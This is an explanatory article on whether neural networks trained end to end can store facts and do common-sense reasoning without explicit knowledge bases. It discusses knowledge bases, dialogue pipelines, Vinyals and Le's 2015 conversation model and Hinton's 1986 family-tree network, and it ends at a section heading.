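# Can networks trained end to end learn facts and common sense without an explicit knowledge representation?

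## Knowledge bases, pipelines and networks trained end to end

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can hold facts about the world and draw conclusions from them. For decades, the usual method was to write the facts down. Someone entered in a database that Paris is the capital of France, and the program looked it up when a user asked. A neural network is instead a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training on examples sets their values. Nobody enters the fact about Paris, but a large network trained on ordinary text will normally name the capital correctly.

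Some researchers hold that a network's parameters contain facts in every sense that matters. Others think a program needs written facts and rules before it can reason reliably. A third group would have a network handle the language and read the facts from a separate store. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, an early statement of the issue, Vinyals and Le (2015) described a network that learned from film subtitles and answered simple factual questions "without any explicit knowledge representation component" beyond its word vectors.

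### Facts and rules written down

An explicit knowledge representation consists of facts and rules in a form that people can read and that a program can look up or reason over, kept apart from the program that uses them. The simplest unit is the triple, one fact written as subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). A stored collection of explicit facts, often with rules for drawing conclusions from them, is a knowledge base. Here is a very small one:

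- (cat, is a, animal)
- (cat, has part, tail)
- (bird, is a, animal)
- (bird, has part, wings)
- Rule: if X is an animal and X has no wings, then X cannot fly.

Suppose a user asks whether a cat can fly. No triple mentions cats and flying together, so the program tries the rule. It puts "cat" in place of X and checks the two conditions. The triple (cat, is a, animal) satisfies the condition about animals. For the condition about wings, the program searches for (cat, has part, wings) and finds nothing. The usual way to interpret a missing fact is the closed-world assumption, which *Knowledge Representation* explains as treating the collection as complete for facts of some kind, so that a missing fact counts as false. Under this assumption the cat has no wings, so both conditions hold and the program derives the new fact that a cat cannot fly. The builder could have entered "a cat has no wings"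 as a fact, but would then have to enter everything else that a cat lacks as well.

The same question about birds stops at the triple linking birds to wings, because the knowledge base contains it. The rule then yields nothing, so it doesn't produce the claim that birds fly, which would be false for ostriches.

If someone adds (bat, is a, animal) to the knowledge base but leaves out the bat's wings, the program will conclude that bats cannot fly, even though its reasoning is valid. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, argued that such errors are unavoidable. A representation stands in for things in the world and always leaves something out, so any program that reasons long and broadly enough about the natural world will reach false conclusions, however sound its logic. Writing the facts down doesn't prevent the mistake about bats, but it lets a person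 trace the mistake to the missing fact and add it.

Davis and colleagues also insisted that a representation is more than a data structure. A diagram of dots and arrows is only a graph until its parts correspond to something, such as parents and children. That correspondence also limits what the diagram may contain, because nobody can be their own ancestor. On this view, trained parameters could also represent facts if the right correspondence exists, so the dispute is about whether the representation has to be explicit.

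### One restaurant request, stage by stage

Conversation programs that book tables or flights were traditionally pipelines, chains of separately designed stages that each pass a defined result to the next. Such a program centres on a frame, a form with slots to fill, such as the departure city, destination and date for a flight. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program, and write that the design dominated industrial dialogue systems for more than thirty years.

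In one of their examples of how the stages work, a user who has already asked for a cheap restaurant says aloud, "Thai food, somewhere downtown."

Speech recognition turns the sound into text, usually with a confidence score. Language understanding then identifies the topic (restaurants, not flights), what the user wants (to find one), and which slots the words fill (food is Thai, area is centre). The user said "downtown", so this stage also has to convert that to the program's standard value, "centre", for instance with a list of synonyms.

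State tracking adds the new values to what the user said earlier. The state is now price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre. Without this stage the program would lose the word "cheap" as soon as the user mentioned Thai food.

The database lookup comes next, followed by the policy, which decides what to do. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a dialogue manager that receives the tracked state and the knowledge base's results. Here the lookup finds a restaurant called The House, and the policy chooses to tell the user about it. With less information, it might have asked a question. In an example from *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022), the user wants an Italian dinner and the policy asks for a price range. A policy can also act on the recogniser's confidence by rejecting an utterance with a very low score, asking "Is that correct?"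 about a doubtful one, and accepting a clear one.

Language generation turns the chosen action into a sentence, "The House serves cheap Thai food", and speech synthesis reads it out. If the user then asks where the restaurant is, the tracker records a request for the address. The pipeline runs again and returns 106 Regent Street.

The knowledge in this system is in the database of restaurants and, less obviously, in the frame, which reflects a designer's decision that a request for a restaurant consists of a price, a cuisine and an area. If a user wants a restaurant where a toddler can make noise, the frame has no slot for that request.

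Parts of a pipeline can be learned. Jurafsky and Martin note that most frame-based systems learn to fill slots from sentences that people have labelled. Such a system is still a pipeline because its designers fixed the stages and what passes between them, so anyone can inspect the intermediate results. In an example from their textbook, a system given the request "Make an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104" fills the person and room slots correctly but puts 11:30 in the time slot. An engineer can see at once which stage caused the error.

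Question-answering programs used a similar but shorter pipeline. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe BASEBALL, a 1961 program that answered questions about American baseball games. It parsed "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7" into a partly empty record: place unknown, team Red Sox, month July, day 7. It then matched this record against its stored games, one of which had Boston in the place field. Question analysis corresponds to language understanding in the restaurant system, matching to the database lookup, and reporting the answer to language generation. Programs that worked from documents replaced matching with two steps, retrieving passages likely to contain the answer and then extracting it.

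### Networks that predict words

A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers learned during training from the words that appear near it in text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reproduces a picture of such vectors in which "sweet" lies close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "soup".

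A recurrent network reads a sequence one word at a time and carries a running internal state, the hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write the step as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous words, $U$ and $W$ are tables of weights that stay the same at every step, and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function that lets the network compute more than weighted sums. After the network has read "can a cat fly", its state depends on all four words. Another table of weights converts the state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

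In practice the state of a simple recurrent network mostly reflects recent words. In the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full", "were" has to agree with "flights", but the singular "airline" is more recent. Such long-range links are also hard to learn, because the correction signal used in training has to travel backwards through every step and tends to shrink to nothing. The best-known remedy is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries a second vector alongside the hidden state and controls it with gates, small groups of weights whose outputs lie mostly near 0 or 1. One gate erases information that is no longer needed, another adds new information, and a third selects what is relevant to the current step. The gates' weights are also learned in training, so nobody has to specify what the network should remember.

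A sequence-to-sequence model uses such networks to read one sequence and write another, for example a question and a reply. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced a version in which one recurrent network, the encoder, compresses the input into a fixed-length vector, and another, the decoder, produces the output word by word from that vector. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reply is "Paris", the model must get that word from its weights, since the input doesn't contain it.

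Training adjusts all the parameters, written together as $\theta$, to make the correct outputs as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_{\theta}(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Each $x_n$ is an input from the training data, $y_n$ is the output that should follow it, and $N$ is the number of such pairs. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the input and the words before it, so the objective amounts to repeatedly predicting the next word. If the correct next word is "no" and the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the logarithm is about −2.3. Raising the probability to 0.5 raises the logarithm to about −0.7, which improves the objective. During training, the network always receives the correct earlier words. When it answers a user, there is no correct reply to draw on, so it uses the words it has already produced.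 *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which applied the method to translation, kept a small number of partial sentences at each step and extended all of them, so that one early choice couldn't determine the result.

In end-to-end training, the error in the final output is used to adjust weights throughout the system. This requires examples of inputs and desired outputs, but no labels for the steps in between. The restaurant pipeline needs people to define the slots and label sentences with them. A sequence-to-sequence model may or may not develop something like slots in its hidden state, and its design doesn't specify where to look for them.

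The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. For a test text $W$ of $T$ words, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{perplexity}(W) = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_T)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity works as an average number of equally likely choices for each word. Take a language with only three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that assigns red a probability of 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each has a perplexity of about 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it gives four of the five words a high probability. Perplexities on real text are larger. On *Wall Street Journal* articles, a model that used only the frequency of single words scored 962, and one that also used the two preceding words scored 109.

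Jurafsky and Martin warn that two perplexities are comparable only when the models share a vocabulary, and that a lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on a task. Perplexity is also a flawed measure of knowledge, because it measures how well a model predicts what people write, whether or not it is true. If a body of text often repeats that goldfish have a three-second memory, a model must give that false claim a high probability to predict the text well.

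Since 2017 a design called the transformer, first meant for machine translation, has largely replaced recurrent networks in language models. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on all earlier words, without a running state to carry their content. The basic training task is still to predict the next word, now over trillions of words. Developers then train the models further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers.

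A network can learn facts by learning to predict words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of completing the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Grammar alone isn't enough to produce "Virginia Woolf", so a network that gets such sentences right has learned something beyond grammar. It can also answer questions with little extra training, because the most likely continuation of a question is often its answer.

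### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that a network manages without explicit knowledge may mean that nobody wrote its knowledge by hand, that it contains no symbolic store of readable facts to look up, or that it consults no outside source when it answers. Any one of these can be true without the others.

| System | Knowledge written by hand for it? | Symbolic store inside? | Outside source consulted when answering? |
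|---|---|---|---|
| The cat-and-wings program | Yes | Yes | No |
| A program that extracts its own triples from web pages and later answers from them | No | Yes | No |
| A network trained on sentences made from a hand-built knowledge base | Yes | No | No |
| A language model answering from its parameters alone | No | No | No |
| A language model that first fetches web pages | No | No | Yes |

"By hand" here means written by people to instruct a program. Film subtitles don't count, because people wrote them for an audience.

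Closed-book question answering gives a model no documents or database, and what the model can answer this way is called its parametric knowledge. Open-book question answering supplies documents, often through retrieval, which means fetching text or facts from outside the parameters before answering. A model can need retrieval for reasons unrelated to how well its parameters store facts. Jurafsky and Martin mention private email and last week's news, which were not in the training text. They also mention factual errors, which do relate to how well the parameters store facts.

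Vinyals and Le's remark is about the symbolic store, so neither evidence that a model does better with a search engine nor the fact that people wrote the training text directly answers it.

### What would count

Researchers can check whether a knowledge base stores a fact by searching for the triple, but the evidence for a network has to be less direct. One right answer to a closed-book question shows little, because a network that answers "no" to everything is right when asked whether cats can fly and wrong when asked whether sparrows can. The answer should therefore change when the subject changes, as from cats to sparrows, and stay the same when only the wording does. Researchers can also use a probe, a small model trained to extract a property, such as a city's latitude, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though not that the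 network uses it. Altering the parameters and checking whether the answer changes comes closer to showing that the network uses the information.

A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the fact or the question may only have failed to elicit it. Jurafsky and Martin report that language models sometimes answer wrongly even when their parameters hold the correct fact.

Davis and colleagues define inference broadly, as "any way to get new expressions from old". This covers guesses and rules of thumb as well as strict logic, so an occasional mistake doesn't disqualify a network. But the conclusion must be new. "Can a cat fly?" is a fair test of the small knowledge base above because anyone can check whether the answer is already stored there. It is a poor test of a network, since the training text may include the answer. This problem is worst for common-sense reasoning, which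 involves drawing everyday conclusions that people usually leave unsaid, because nobody can be sure that the training text never states them.

A better test uses an invented animal. The system is told that a dax is an animal without wings, then asked whether a dax can fly. The cat-and-wings program can derive the answer from one new triple, (dax, is a, animal), because it treats a missing wings triple as "no wings". A network that has only memorised sentences about cats has no sentence about a dax to recall. If a network answers "no", and changes its answer when told that the dax has wings, its answers depend on the premises in roughly the way that reasoning requires. It could still be following a loose association between wings and flight. Distinguishing this from reasoning takes longer chains of premises, and conclusions that contradict what the training text would suggest.

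## The 2015 conversation model that raised the question

Vinyals and Le of Google presented their model at a workshop of the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning. It was a sequence-to-sequence model whose only task was to predict the next line of a conversation from the lines just before it. They trained one version on chats from a computer helpdesk and another on film subtitles. The remark about knowledge representation concerns the subtitle version. The helpdesk version's task was easier because its conversations kept to one subject.

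### The helpdesk network and the subtitle network

In the helpdesk chats, which were typically about 400 words long, a specialist helped a customer solve a computer problem. Vinyals and Le removed common names, numbers and full web addresses, which left 30 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) for training. Their network had one LSTM layer of 1,024 memory cells and a vocabulary of 20,000 words. It reached a perplexity of 8, compared with 18 for an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words.

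In one sample session, a user cannot reach the company's private network. The program asks for the operating system, the error message and whether the user is at home or at work, then sends a link to a page that contained information on the problem. In another session, a user whose browser keeps crashing says that he runs Linux. The program asks whether the machine runs Windows, states that it runs Linux, and then asks whether it has Windows XP or Windows 7. After the user repeats himself, the program gives him Linux commands. A pipeline's state tracker would have stored the operating system in a slot, but this network seems to have retained the word "linux" only some of the time.

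The subtitle data was much larger and messier, with 62 million sentences (923 million tokens) for training. The files don't mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every line as a reply to the line before it, although the same character was often still talking. This network had two LSTM layers of 4,096 cells each and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Its perplexity was 17, compared with 28 for an n-gram model that used the four preceding words.

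Based on those two perplexities, the network gave the correct next word about 1.6 times the probability that the n-gram model did, on a geometric average. That is a real improvement, but its cause is unclear. The n-gram model uses only the previous four words, so by the middle of a reply it can no longer use the question. Much of the network's advantage may therefore come from keeping track of what the other speaker said, and perplexity doesn't distinguish that from knowledge about cats.

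### What the subtitle network got right and wrong

Vinyals and Le published seven short conversations with the network trained on subtitles. The one on general knowledge contains sixteen questions. The network answered ten correctly, if "he is a hero" counts as a correct answer to who Skywalker is.

Four of the ten are about cats: a cat has a tail, has no wings, cannot fly and has four legs. The network also said that the sky is blue (in answer to two differently worded questions), that a leaf is green, that a yellow car is yellow and that two plus two is four. Among its mistakes, it called Bill Clinton a billionaire, answered "water" when asked the colour of water and said that blood is the same colour as a black eye. It also said that a spider has three legs, that a centipede has eight and that ten minus two is seventy-two.

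Counting the correct answers overstates the evidence that the network had learned facts. The question about the yellow car contains its own answer, and one of the sky questions offered "blue or black". Three of the cat questions needed only a yes or a no. That leaves five answers the network had to supply itself: Skywalker, the cat's legs, the sky, the leaf and two plus two. Film characters could easily have said any of these.

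The questions about legs are the most useful because they change only the animal. The network answered all three with a number, so it had learned what kind of word answers a "how many legs" question, but only its number for the cat was right. It gave eight for the centipede, which would have been correct for the spider. It added "I think" to both the correct answer about cats and the wrong one about spiders, so the phrase didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

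There was no matching question about whether a bird has wings, so the samples don't show whether the "no" had anything to do with cats. *Building Conversational Dialog-Systems using Sequence-To-Sequence Learning*, a 2017 bachelor's thesis by von Grünigen and Weilenmann, gives some reason to doubt that it did. They trained a half-size version of the model on film subtitles and put many of the same questions to six copies saved at different points in training. When asked whether a cat has a wing, the first three copies produced "yes" or "yeah", the fourth "no", the fifth only "a", and the sixth "i m not a fan". For the colour of a yellow car, the fourth and fifth copies gave blue and the last gave yellow. For ten minus two, the answers included "four", "ten" and "ten dollars", but never eight.

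If the students had stopped training at the fourth saved copy, they could have reported that their network had learned that cats have no wings. The original model was twice the size, and its answers may have been much steadier. But Vinyals and Le published their model's answers without reporting whether they stayed the same as training continued, and one right answer from one saved copy is weak evidence that the fact is stored.

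In some samples, the user supplied the fact he later asked for. When he said his name was David and asked what it was, the network answered "david", and when he changed the name to John, the answer changed too. This is a fair test of whether the network uses earlier parts of the conversation, but it doesn't test whether knowledge is stored in the weights.

The opinion questions are better evidence for stored knowledge. The network called the footballer Messi "a great player" and Cleopatra "very regal", and it used "he", "she" or "it" to suit the subject, though none of this was in the questions. The weights evidently held some information about what kind of person or thing each name refers to, even if they held few exact facts.

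In the best-known failure, the network said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" Vinyals and Le considered the lack of a consistent personality perhaps a worse problem than the short and sometimes unsatisfying answers. This fault differs from the one about the number of legs on a spider, because a chatbot has no correct profession. The subtitles contain lines spoken by both lawyers and doctors, and nothing in training required the network to pick one profession. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) reported more consistent answers after modelling individual speakers, and contradictory answers later became a separate research subject.

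### Two hundred questions against CleverBot

For a broader test, Vinyals and Le compared the network with CleverBot, a popular web chatbot. Four people read both programs' replies to 200 questions and chose the better reply or declared a tie. A result counted when at least three of the four agreed. They preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, called 20 ties, and disagreed on the other 23. The network won 62 per cent of the questions that had a winner, and slightly under half of all 200.

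The judges chose the better reply, and nobody marked the replies for correctness. To the question "What's thirty plus forty?" the network replied "Sixty?" and CleverBot replied "What should we talk about?". Neither reply is correct, but the judges disagreed about which was better. A judge could reasonably prefer the wrong number because it at least responds to the question. A network could therefore win this contest mostly by giving the right kind of answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

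Vinyals and Le also printed CleverBot's replies to some of the earlier questions:

| Subject of the question | Subtitle network | CleverBot |
|---|---|---|
| A cat's legs | Four | "An ant" |
| A centipede's legs | Eight | Between thirty and two hundred |
| Whether a cat can fly | No | Asked for the name of the user's husband |
| The colour of a yellow car | Yellow | Brown |
| Who Skywalker is | A hero | Anakin or Luke, both from *Star Wars* |

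Most of CleverBot's replies are poor, but it did better than the network on questions about centipedes and Skywalker. Vinyals and Le wrongly described CleverBot as built on hand-written rules, which would be unlikely to produce this mixture. According to *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company behind the chatbot, CleverBot records what its users type. It replies by comparing the current conversation with past ones and returning something a person once said at a similar point. At the time it was searching about 279 million stored exchanges. Existor did use hand-written rules to filter the database, for example to keep out swearing. Lecture slides from Princeton University also class CleverBot as information retrieval and list rule-based chatbots separately. CleverBot presumably found a good answer about centipedes that someone had once typed.

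Both programs drew on things people had said. CleverBot stored the sentences and searched them, while the network had only its weights when it replied. CleverBot's database was readable, but it was hardly a knowledge base, because it held jokes and nonsense along with facts. The contest therefore didn't compare learned knowledge with knowledge that experts had written down, and it doesn't show how the network would have done against a program with a table of animals and how many legs they have.

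Other researchers kept using the 200 questions to compare chatbots, again by asking which replies people preferred. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, used them to compare ten systems, with paid online workers as judges. Across the experiments, agreement between workers ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one pairing on these questions, Lee and colleagues found 54 cases in which a worker had chosen a clearly worse reply. A chatbot called Blender beat more rivals than either of two sets of replies written by people. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports a total of more than 33,000 pairwise judgements on these questions. They provide a lot of evidence about which replies people like, but they can't establish how many facts a network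 knows.

### Testing the remark

After the samples, Vinyals and Le wrote that the model could remember facts and perform common-sense reasoning. They were surprised that it did so without "any explicit knowledge representation component" other than the parameters in the word vectors.

The main part of the remark describes the design correctly, since the network had no triples, rules of inference or database to consult. The exception for word vectors is harder to defend. A word vector isn't an explicit representation either, because nobody can read "has four legs" off a list of numbers, and word vectors were only some of the parameters that training adjusted. In a standard LSTM layer of 4,096 cells, the weights that carry the state from one step to the next alone number four times 4,096 squared, or about 67 million, and this network had two layers.

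Vinyals and Le did not test the word vectors alone. They could, for instance, have kept the trained vectors, replaced the recurrent weights with random ones and asked the questions again. The network's answers suggest that the vectors were not enough by themselves. The vector for "cat" is the same in the questions about a tail and a wing, but the network answered yes to one and no to the other, so some part of it had to combine "cat" with "tail" or "wing". The vectors might still have held most of the relevant information, with the other weights merely comparing them, but we can't tell from the samples.

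Vinyals and Le also argued that the network was doing more than looking up stored questions. Apart from those in the first conversation, which consisted of greetings and personal questions, most of the printed questions did not appear in the training set. The training set could still have contained close paraphrases. Among its 62 million sentences, a character may well ask how many legs a cat has or remark that cats can't fly.

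The samples are considerably weaker evidence of common-sense reasoning than of memory. A paraphrase in the training text doesn't undermine the claim that weights can store facts, because the network had to learn about cats from somewhere and still had to keep the fact in its weights until someone asked. But the network may only have repeated a line about cats without reasoning, and the samples contain nothing like the question about the invented dax.

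Vinyals and Le chose which conversations to print. They included the seventy-two and the three-legged spider, but a hand-picked set can't show how often the model answered correctly, and they published no such rate for the 200 questions. Earlier in the paper, they had listed the lack of any model "to ensure consistency and general world knowledge" as an obvious limitation. Their later remark is compatible with that limitation if it means only what the samples support, that a network with no written facts had picked up a few common ones from film dialogue.

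### Other conversation networks of the same year

Vinyals and Le cited two earlier conversation models that could be trained end to end, although *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018), a survey, credits them with the first. In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) had trained recurrent networks on 4.4 million pairs of posts and replies from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Their networks also wrote whole replies word by word.

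Shang and colleagues used a more demanding form of human evaluation. Five judges rated each reply as suitable, neutral or unsuitable, and had to rate it unsuitable if it contradicted the post or missed its subject. On 110 new posts, 39 per cent of the best network's replies were suitable and 24 per cent were unsuitable. For a retrieval system that searched the same 4.4 million pairs, the figures were 30 and 32 per cent.

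The retrieval system sometimes returned an old reply with the wrong person's name. The networks rarely made that mistake because, as Shang and colleagues observed, they tended to reply in general terms and hardly ever produced names or dates. This helps in small talk, but it is discouraging evidence about whether the networks store facts, because names and dates make up much of a knowledge base.

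*A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (Sordoni, Galley and colleagues, 2015) described the other early model, in which the network had a smaller role in the tests. A translation program and a retrieval system proposed replies to Twitter messages, and the network scored each reply using the message and the turn before it. Sordoni and colleagues stressed that the state of the conversation was "completely latent", with no hand-coded labels. Serban and colleagues soon added a hierarchical model that treated a conversation as a sequence of utterances and each utterance as a sequence of words.

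### Why the networks kept saying "I don't know"

These models tended to give generic replies, a fault that bears directly on what they had learned. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a four-layer sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. When asked for its name, the model ranked "I don't know" first and "My name is Robert" well below it. Four stock phrases, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 per cent of its replies to film dialogue, yet only 0.45 per cent of the sentences in the training data contained the words "I don't know". Li and colleagues saw the same tendency in the models of Vinyals and Le, Sordoni and colleagues, and Serban and colleagues.

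The cause lies in how such a model chooses a reply. It looks for the reply $T$ with the highest probability given the message $S$. Specific answers have to share the probability among themselves, because a character might be called Robert, John or any of a thousand other names. "I don't know", as *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out, is a plausible response to almost any question. It can come first without being especially likely. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for replies that are common whatever the message:

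$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_{T}\ \{\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)\}$$

Here $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply when the message is ignored, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that after "How old are you?" a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 and "Twenty-five" a probability of 0.005. Under the ordinary rule, the model replies "I don't know". Without the question, suppose the two replies have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. With $\lambda$ at 1, "I don't know" scores log 2, about 0.7, and "Twenty-five" scores log 50, about 3.9, so the model gives the specific reply instead. In practice the full penalty tended to produce ungrammatical sentences, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words. On film dialogue, the number of different words rose from 0.56 to 1.84 per cent of all words produced.

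Li and colleagues changed only how the conversation model's replies were chosen, not how the model was trained. The more specific replies were already among its candidates, but ranked lower. So one of these networks may reply "I don't know" even when its weights contain an answer. The half-size rebuild behaved similarly. When von Grünigen and Weilenmann had it list 200 candidate replies to "what year were you born?", the list included "1991" but also "missouri", and they did not consider the top-ranked reply useful.

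The conversations Vinyals and Le printed contain fewer stock phrases than one would expect from these figures. This may be partly because they chose which conversations to print. It is probably also because of the greedy method they described, in which the program takes the most probable word at each step and never revises it. Li and colleagues found that on Twitter data this method gave more varied replies than a wide search did, because it often misses the bland sentence that has the highest probability overall.

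The penalty removed the bland replies but did not make the remaining ones true. The candidate answers to "How old are you?" then included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long", and the first answer to "What is your name?" was "Blue!".

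## The case that learned parameters are enough

The 2015 subtitle network learned too little to settle the question. It was based on the idea that a network can pick up facts, and the everyday inferences that go with them, by adjusting its weights to fit examples. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, had demonstrated this idea in 1986 with a network small enough to inspect.

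### Two family trees in a few hundred weights

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Using twelve relations, such as father and niece, he could state the information in the trees as 104 facts, for example that Colin's aunts are Jennifer and Margaret.

The network had 24 input units for people and 12 for relations. Each group fed its own six units, which had to describe the person or relation in compressed form. These twelve units fed a central layer of twelve, then a layer of six, and finally 24 output units, one for each person. If every unit connects to all the units it feeds, that makes 576 weights. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the input units for Colin and "has aunt". Only the output units for Jennifer and Margaret should then come on. *Learning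 representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the same network and counted a triple as known if the network could produce the third term from the first two.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times. He used back-propagation, a method that works out how much each weight contributed to the error and changes it accordingly. The trained network answered all 100 correctly, which didn't surprise him. He then tested it on the four facts he had held back. One trained copy got all four right, and another, which had started from different random weights, got three.

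Eight answers are a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the results when there were 24 people to choose from. Simple association would have favoured wrong answers, because in training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers and never with the right one. A knowledge base containing the same 100 facts would have returned nothing for the missing four unless it also had rules, but with a few kinship rules it could have derived the answers without any training. The network design also needed nearly the whole tree for training, and it generalised badly when many facts were missing.

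Hinton examined the six units that represented people to find the explanation. One encoded whether a person was English or Italian. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information, since every name was equally different from every other. No unit encoded a person's sex, probably because the relation in the question already determines the sex of the answer.

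Features like these are nearly enough to answer the question about Colin by elimination. He is English, which narrows the answer to twelve people. An aunt belongs to the generation above his, which leaves six, and is a woman, which leaves his mother and his two aunts. Hinton used the term "micro-inference" for inferring some features of the answer from some features of the person and the relation. Each micro-inference helps with many facts, so the network doesn't have to store each fact separately.

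Some theorists treated a concept as a bundle of features, and others as a position in a graph of relations, which is close to a knowledge base. *Lecture 4b*, a set of notes on Hinton's later course, records his view that both sides were wrong, because a network can use feature vectors to implement the graph. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, he similarly said that a network turned graph-like facts into features, then used the features to derive more facts that fitted the graph. In this sense its knowledge had a structure, though not one a person could look up.

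The training facts were hand-written triples, so the experiment is evidence that weights can replace a symbolic store, but not that a network can learn facts nobody has prepared for it. Hinton also knew of no general theory of how a learner should extend examples to new cases, so he could only show that the results were sensible in particular domains.

### Why supporters expected it to work beyond families

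One complaint about hand-written knowledge is that its builders must choose the right terms as well as enter the facts. Hinton compared this with chemistry, where the laws are much easier to find once you have the categories "acid", "salt" and "base". The people who built Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge, had to choose such categories themselves, whereas the family network learned "generation" in training. In his Turing lecture (*Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*), Hinton gave the example of a program that describes a picture in words. People tried for a long time to write one and couldn't, but a system based purely on learning eventually worked quite well.

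That example is about perception, where people can't explain how they do the task. But people can easily state that Paris is the capital of France, so the argument is stronger against hand-written common sense than against hand-written tables of capitals.

A second argument is that what a network learns about one thing can carry over to similar things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes networks that represent each thing as a pattern over many units, rather than using the most obvious design of one unit per thing. Similar things can have similar patterns, so a change to the weights that improves an answer about one thing also affects answers about similar things. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave the example of a network trained on news stories. It learns very similar vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and for Sweden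 and Norway, so it can apply much of what it has learned about Tuesdays to Wednesdays.

An n-gram model can't do this because it only counts sequences of separate words. The subtitle network's vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ different five-word sequences, and the 923 million tokens of subtitles can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A model that relies on counts has little information about a new sequence, even if its training data contained many with nearly the same meaning.

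Sharing representations between similar things risks mixing up exact facts about them. Sweden and Norway have much in common but different capitals, so a network that gives them very similar vectors must still store that difference somewhere. The family network had a mild form of this problem. On all four test questions, it slightly activated the matching person in the wrong family.

The argument from prediction applies to common sense as well as to facts such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A model predicts text better if it gives "shattered" a high probability after "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", and better still if it switches to "bounced" when "tennis ball" replaces "glass". LeCun and colleagues wrote more generally that hidden layers learn to represent the input in whatever way makes the output easy to predict.

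However, learning a rare fact improves prediction very little. Suppose a fact comes up three times in all the subtitles, and learning it raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.5 each time. The average log-probability over the whole text improves by about five billionths. Slightly better guesses about common words would improve it far more. A small network should therefore learn grammar and popular facts first, which fits what the subtitle network got right. Supporters have to assume that larger networks with more training eventually learn the rare facts too.

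### Thought vectors and common sense

In logic, a symbol has no internal structure that matters and can only be the same as another symbol or different from it, so reasoning requires rules with variables, like the X in the rule about wings. Networks have no such rules. In their review, LeCun and colleagues described the networks' arithmetic on vectors as the kind of fast, intuitive inference "that underpins effortless commonsense reasoning". On this account, a person who concludes that a cat can't fly relies on many analogies at once, each making the conclusion a little more plausible.

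Their main evidence was machine translation. Recurrent networks had quickly become competitive with the best translation systems, and LeCun and colleagues thought this raised "serious doubts" about whether understanding a sentence requires symbolic expressions and rules of inference. But translation is a rather indirect test of common sense, because a program can translate "the cat flew over the house" correctly without knowing that cats don't fly. They were more cautious about complex reasoning, which they said researchers would still have to combine with learned representations. They also praised networks with an added memory, so they weren't committed to keeping everything in the weights.

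In a Reddit answer copied in *hintons ama is must read* (2015), Hinton described the final hidden state of a translation network's encoder as its representation of the "thought" that the sentence expresses. A successful translation shows that this state keeps much of the sentence's meaning, but calling it a "thought" is an interpretation. The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported his prediction that computers would have common sense within a decade.

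In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton later restated the disagreement as one between two paradigms. In the logic-inspired paradigm, researchers design both the expressions that hold the knowledge and the rules that operate on them. In the brain-inspired paradigm, they design only the method for changing the network's connections, and the network learns the knowledge from data.

### Sutton's argument from computing power

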